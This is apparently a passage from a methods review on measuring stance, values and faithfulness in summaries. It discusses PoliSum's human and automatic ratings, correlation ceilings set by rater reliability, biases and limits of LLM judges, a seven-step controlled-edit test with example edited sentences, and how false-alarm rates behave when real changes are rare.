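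| Mixtral | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 40 |

GPT-4o's summaries scored higher than the website's human-written ones on every point. Their lead was largest for reasoning. Length probably explains much of that lead, because the human-written summaries are half as long and some give no reason, including one that reads, in full, "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation."

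None of the six students described themselves as conservative. Their ratings of left and right summaries did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show whether conservatives would have recognised their own position in the summaries of the right.

Deas and McKeown also built automatic versions of the first three ratings. The stance metric used a classifier to label the stance of the model's summary and the website's summary toward the topic's headline, then measured the difference. For object, another model extracted key phrases from the summary and the passages, and BERTScore compared them. The intensity metric used a lexicon, as *NeuS* does, to compare the emotional arousal of the loaded words in the two texts.

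The metrics' Kendall correlations with the students' ratings ranged from -0.10 to 0.09. The metrics ranked the three models in largely the same order as the students did, but only six orders are possible, so this is weak evidence for the metrics.

The stance metric was unlikely to match the students' ratings because it compared each summary with the website's version, while the students compared it with the passages. The students rated the website's versions only 2.9 for stance. Some of the headlines, such as "Race and Corona", were also unusable as targets because they don't name anything a person could be for or against.

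Factual consistency metrics did little better. SummaC's correlations with the five ratings ranged from -0.01 to 0.08, and AlignScore's from -0.01 to 0.20. The researchers saw no noticeable errors in either of a pair of summaries about Attorney General William Barr's testimony, yet AlignScore gave the left summary 0.8 out of 100 and the right summary 94.4. BLEURT, which estimates how close a text is to a reference summary, did best, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.29.

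### What a low correlation shows

A correlation near zero may be the fault of the ratings instead of the metric. If individual raters correlate with one another at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of R, and the square root of R is the highest correlation that even a perfect measure can expect:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

ceiling = √R

The expected correlation is the measure's correlation with noise-free ratings multiplied by this ceiling. With two raters per summary, as in PoliSum, a measure whose noise-free correlation is 0.6 would do as follows:

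| Correlation between raters | Reliability of their average | Ceiling | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

These are Pearson correlations. Kendall's coefficient would be lower, about 0.17 in the last row, but still nearly twice the highest of PoliSum's six figures (three metrics for each side). With 120 model-written summaries per side, each figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could explain one low figure but is unlikely to explain all six. Noisy ratings alone are therefore unlikely to explain the low correlations. Deas and McKeown suggest another possible reason, that the metrics cannot distinguish between summaries of similar quality.

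In other cases, a measure's low correlation with human ratings looks better when compared with the ceiling set by human disagreement. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three model judges rate how comprehensive models' legal reasoning was. The judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) far more than the people did (0.09), but each judge's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a pattern shared among models rather than human judgment. However, if the human alpha is roughly the correlation between raters, the ceiling is only about 0.48, and GPT-5.5, the judge with the highest correlation, reached about 70 percent of it.

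Reliable ratings can also disagree with a judge because the raters measured something else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the two panels that rated the summaries in *SummEval*, one of three experts and one of five crowd workers. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. Each panel's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.8, and the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

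The crowd's ratings varied between articles but hardly at all between the systems that wrote the summaries. The cause is unknown, though the experts, unlike the crowd, had seen one another's scores before their final round. A data error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right article would produce the same pattern, so researchers should rule it out first. Whatever the cause, a correlation with "human ratings" means little unless the researchers say who the humans were. The crowd and the experts also favoured different prompts when they rated moral framing.

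### Model judges in place of readers

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, most researchers now use model judges instead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review, argues that this repeats an old fault, since benchmarks inconsistently define the qualities they measure. Model judges also have their own weaknesses.

One problem is that a model judge's agreement with human readers can depend on the numbers used in the scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models rate the coherence of summaries on several five-step scales. Qwen2.5-14B's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.31 on a scale from 2 to 6. Llama 3.1 8B did best on a scale from 3 to 7 (0.43) and worst on a scale from 2 to 6 (0.26). On the 2-to-6 scale, the Llama models tended to give a score of 4 and the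 Qwen models a score of 2, so comparing two Qwen models would not have exposed the problem. Larger models may be steadier, but anyone who asks a judge to rate stance from -2 to 2 should try another range too.

Judges also differ in what they count as neutral. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 25 percent. With a single judge, the researchers could have concluded either that most articles were neutral or that most were biased, depending on the model. The wording of the prompt mattered less, since 86 percent of the labels stayed the same when the researchers removed the definition of neutrality.

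All four judges, including Grok, still rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Comparisons between texts may therefore be more trustworthy than a judge's absolute labels. Grok found the smallest difference between the two encyclopedias, possibly because it was lenient toward its own writing. But Grok also called most articles neutral, which leaves less room for any difference.

Fujinuma cites other studies in which model judges favoured their own output or that of models from the same family. This matters whenever one company's models both write and judge the summaries. Using unrelated judges avoids this problem, but those judges may still share a political leaning. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three judges unrelated to the tested models agreed closely on political stance (alpha 0.91 and 0.82 on two sets of responses). The paper still cautions that a model's labels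 cannot be separated from its own leanings.

A judge may also let one quality affect its score for another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested for this by grouping texts according to whether people's score for the target quality was close to their scores for the other qualities. A judge that keeps the qualities apart should agree with people equally well on both groups. When three models judged the consistency of *SummEval* summaries, their correlations with the human scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22. For FActScore, which checks one fact at a time, the difference was at most 0.06. A judge of stance could similarly mark down a summary that reports the author's position correctly but is clumsily written.

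An LLM judge's internal activity may predict expert ratings better than the scores it reports. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, published in November 2026, examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they scored *SummEval* summaries. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that activity. For coherence, Gemma's reported scores agreed with the experts' ratings at an alpha of 0.50, and the probe's predictions at 0.68. For fluency, the figures were -0.42 and 0.56. Consistency was an exception for Gemma, whose reported scores agreed with the experts more closely than the probe's predictions did (0.64 against 0.56).

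The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the judges were given none. The fluency prompt specified text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so Gemma may have scored them lower for something the experts ignored. Correcting the judges' reported scores with the same 1,280 ratings might have narrowed the gap. The study did not test stance or values. Even if probes work for these, researchers will need models whose internal activity they can inspect, which rules out most commercial judges.

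### Judges tested on stance labels

Some recent studies have tested model judges on stance itself, with mixed results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three model judges rated the stance of 200 responses written by language models. The model judges' median rating correlated at 0.85 with the human median, compared with an average of 0.77 between two people. The two medians fell on the same side of neutral in 80.5 percent of cases, compared with 75.9 percent for pairs of people. By this test, a panel of model judges matches human ratings about as well as another person does.

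*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between three judges and three people on 100 responses. The researchers chose those responses from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so this is closer to a worst case. Osman and colleagues found 31 of 35 stance labels correct, but because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 74 to 95 percent. All three studies used text that models wrote in response to political prompts or posts, and none tested whether a judge can compare a long article with its summary.

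The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent of which were against it. One model labelled 27.9 percent "against" and the other two 43.9 percent, and many of the tweets they missed were labelled neutral. Even with the best of four prompts, the figure reached only 53.9 percent. If a judge like this detected opposition in a blunt editorial but not in its calmer summary, it would wrongly score the summary as having neutralised the author's stance.

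A correct total can also hide wrong labels. One of Kotte's models correctly estimated that 43.0 percent of another set of tweets were hate speech, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others. A study that checks only whether a judge reproduces the overall share of left-leaning or opposed texts could miss errors like these.

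Values are harder still to validate, because people so often disagree about the right label.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing a summary themselves, so they know what a measure should detect. Ri and colleagues did this with omitted, reversed and opposing key points, but not with weakened claims or substituted values.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for testing other measures. The researchers edited scientific claims and tested whether seven judges changed their verdicts on whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader or more confident, and others only reworded it. Three people labelled all 478 edits without knowing what each was meant to do, and the researchers kept those that a majority read as intended.

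The judges passed 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but flagged only 31.9 percent of the real changes, including 44.5 percent of strengthened quantifiers and 21.0 percent of removed hedges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best judge, at 56.1 percent overall. These rates are comparable because the researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that it passed at least 90 percent of the harmless edits.

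After the human check, the researchers had to discard two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, padding and elaboration, because people could not agree on whether they changed the claim. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", did add a claim. People also accepted only 58 percent of the edits that restated a single observation as a standing fact. Peters and Chin-Yee's count of broadened conclusions relies heavily on a similar change of tense, so it probably includes many changes that readers would not notice.

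For summaries, a test along these lines could have seven steps:

1. Choose sources in which several readers, from different political sides, have labelled the target, the stance, its strength, the values behind it and who holds it.
2. Write a short summary of each source that those readers accept as faithful.
3. Make copies of the summary that each change one thing.
4. Make other copies that change only the wording. Reword the rest of the altered copies too, since Kaliutau found that rewording makes judges overlook a planted change.
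5. Ask new readers to compare every copy with the source, without telling them which copies were altered. Keep the copies that most of them read as intended.
6. Run the measure several times. Report the detection rate for each kind of change and the false alarm rate for each kind of harmless edit.
7. Repeat the comparison with readers on ordinary summaries that nobody has altered.

If a language model makes the edits, it should come from a different family than the judge. The shelter passage could supply these test cases:

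| Edit | Summary | What should register it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The council should reject the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is indefensible. | |
| Reverse | The council should approve the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is defensible. | Stance |
| Omit | The plan to close the night shelter would put forty people on the street. | Stance and argument coverage |
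| Weaken | The council might want to reject the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is indefensible. | Strength |
| Swap moral terms | The council should reject the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is a danger to the town. | Values |
| Attribute to others | Campaigners say the council should reject the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is indefensible. | Who holds the stance |
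| Attribute to the author | The author says the council should reject the plan to close the night shelter, because putting forty people on the street is indefensible. | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Putting forty people on the street is indefensible, so the council should turn down the plan to close the night shelter. | Nothing |

A single accuracy figure for all these edits would be misleading, because no measure should react to every row. A stance label should not change when the moral terms are swapped or when the summary attributes the view to its author. The second edit would catch a labelling rule that treats reported views as neutral.

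### When real changes are rare

Suppose a stance check detects 90 percent of reversals and wrongly flags 10 percent of faithful summaries. If 20 of 1,000 summaries reverse the source's stance, the check will flag 18 of them and 98 of the 980 faithful ones. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or 16 percent, will be right.

| Real reversals in 1,000 summaries | False alarm rate | Reversals caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
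|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row resembles a typical test set, in which half the items contain a planted change. The check looks excellent on such a set but poor on ordinary summaries, where it would estimate the share of reversals at 11.6 percent when the true share is 2 percent. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct that estimate, but it can't identify which flags are wrong.

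Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If a check caught all 20 reversals but still raised 98 false alarms, only 17 percent of the summaries it flagged would contain a reversal. Subtle changes are even harder to detect. If the rates that Chen and colleagues measured for removed hedges applied to summaries, and 20 of 1,000 summaries had lost a hedge, a judge would catch about four of them and raise 54 false alarms.

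A test therefore needs many more harmless edits than its designers might expect. A check that raises no false alarms on 100 paraphrases could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise 29 false alarms for 18 real reversals on the 1,000 summaries above.

Even a check with many false alarms can save work. In the first row of the table, someone who read only the 116 flagged summaries would find 18 of the 20 reversals. The other two would be among the 884 unflagged summaries, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain neither. Ordinary summaries are therefore good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring how many rare changes a check misses, so the planted edits are also needed.
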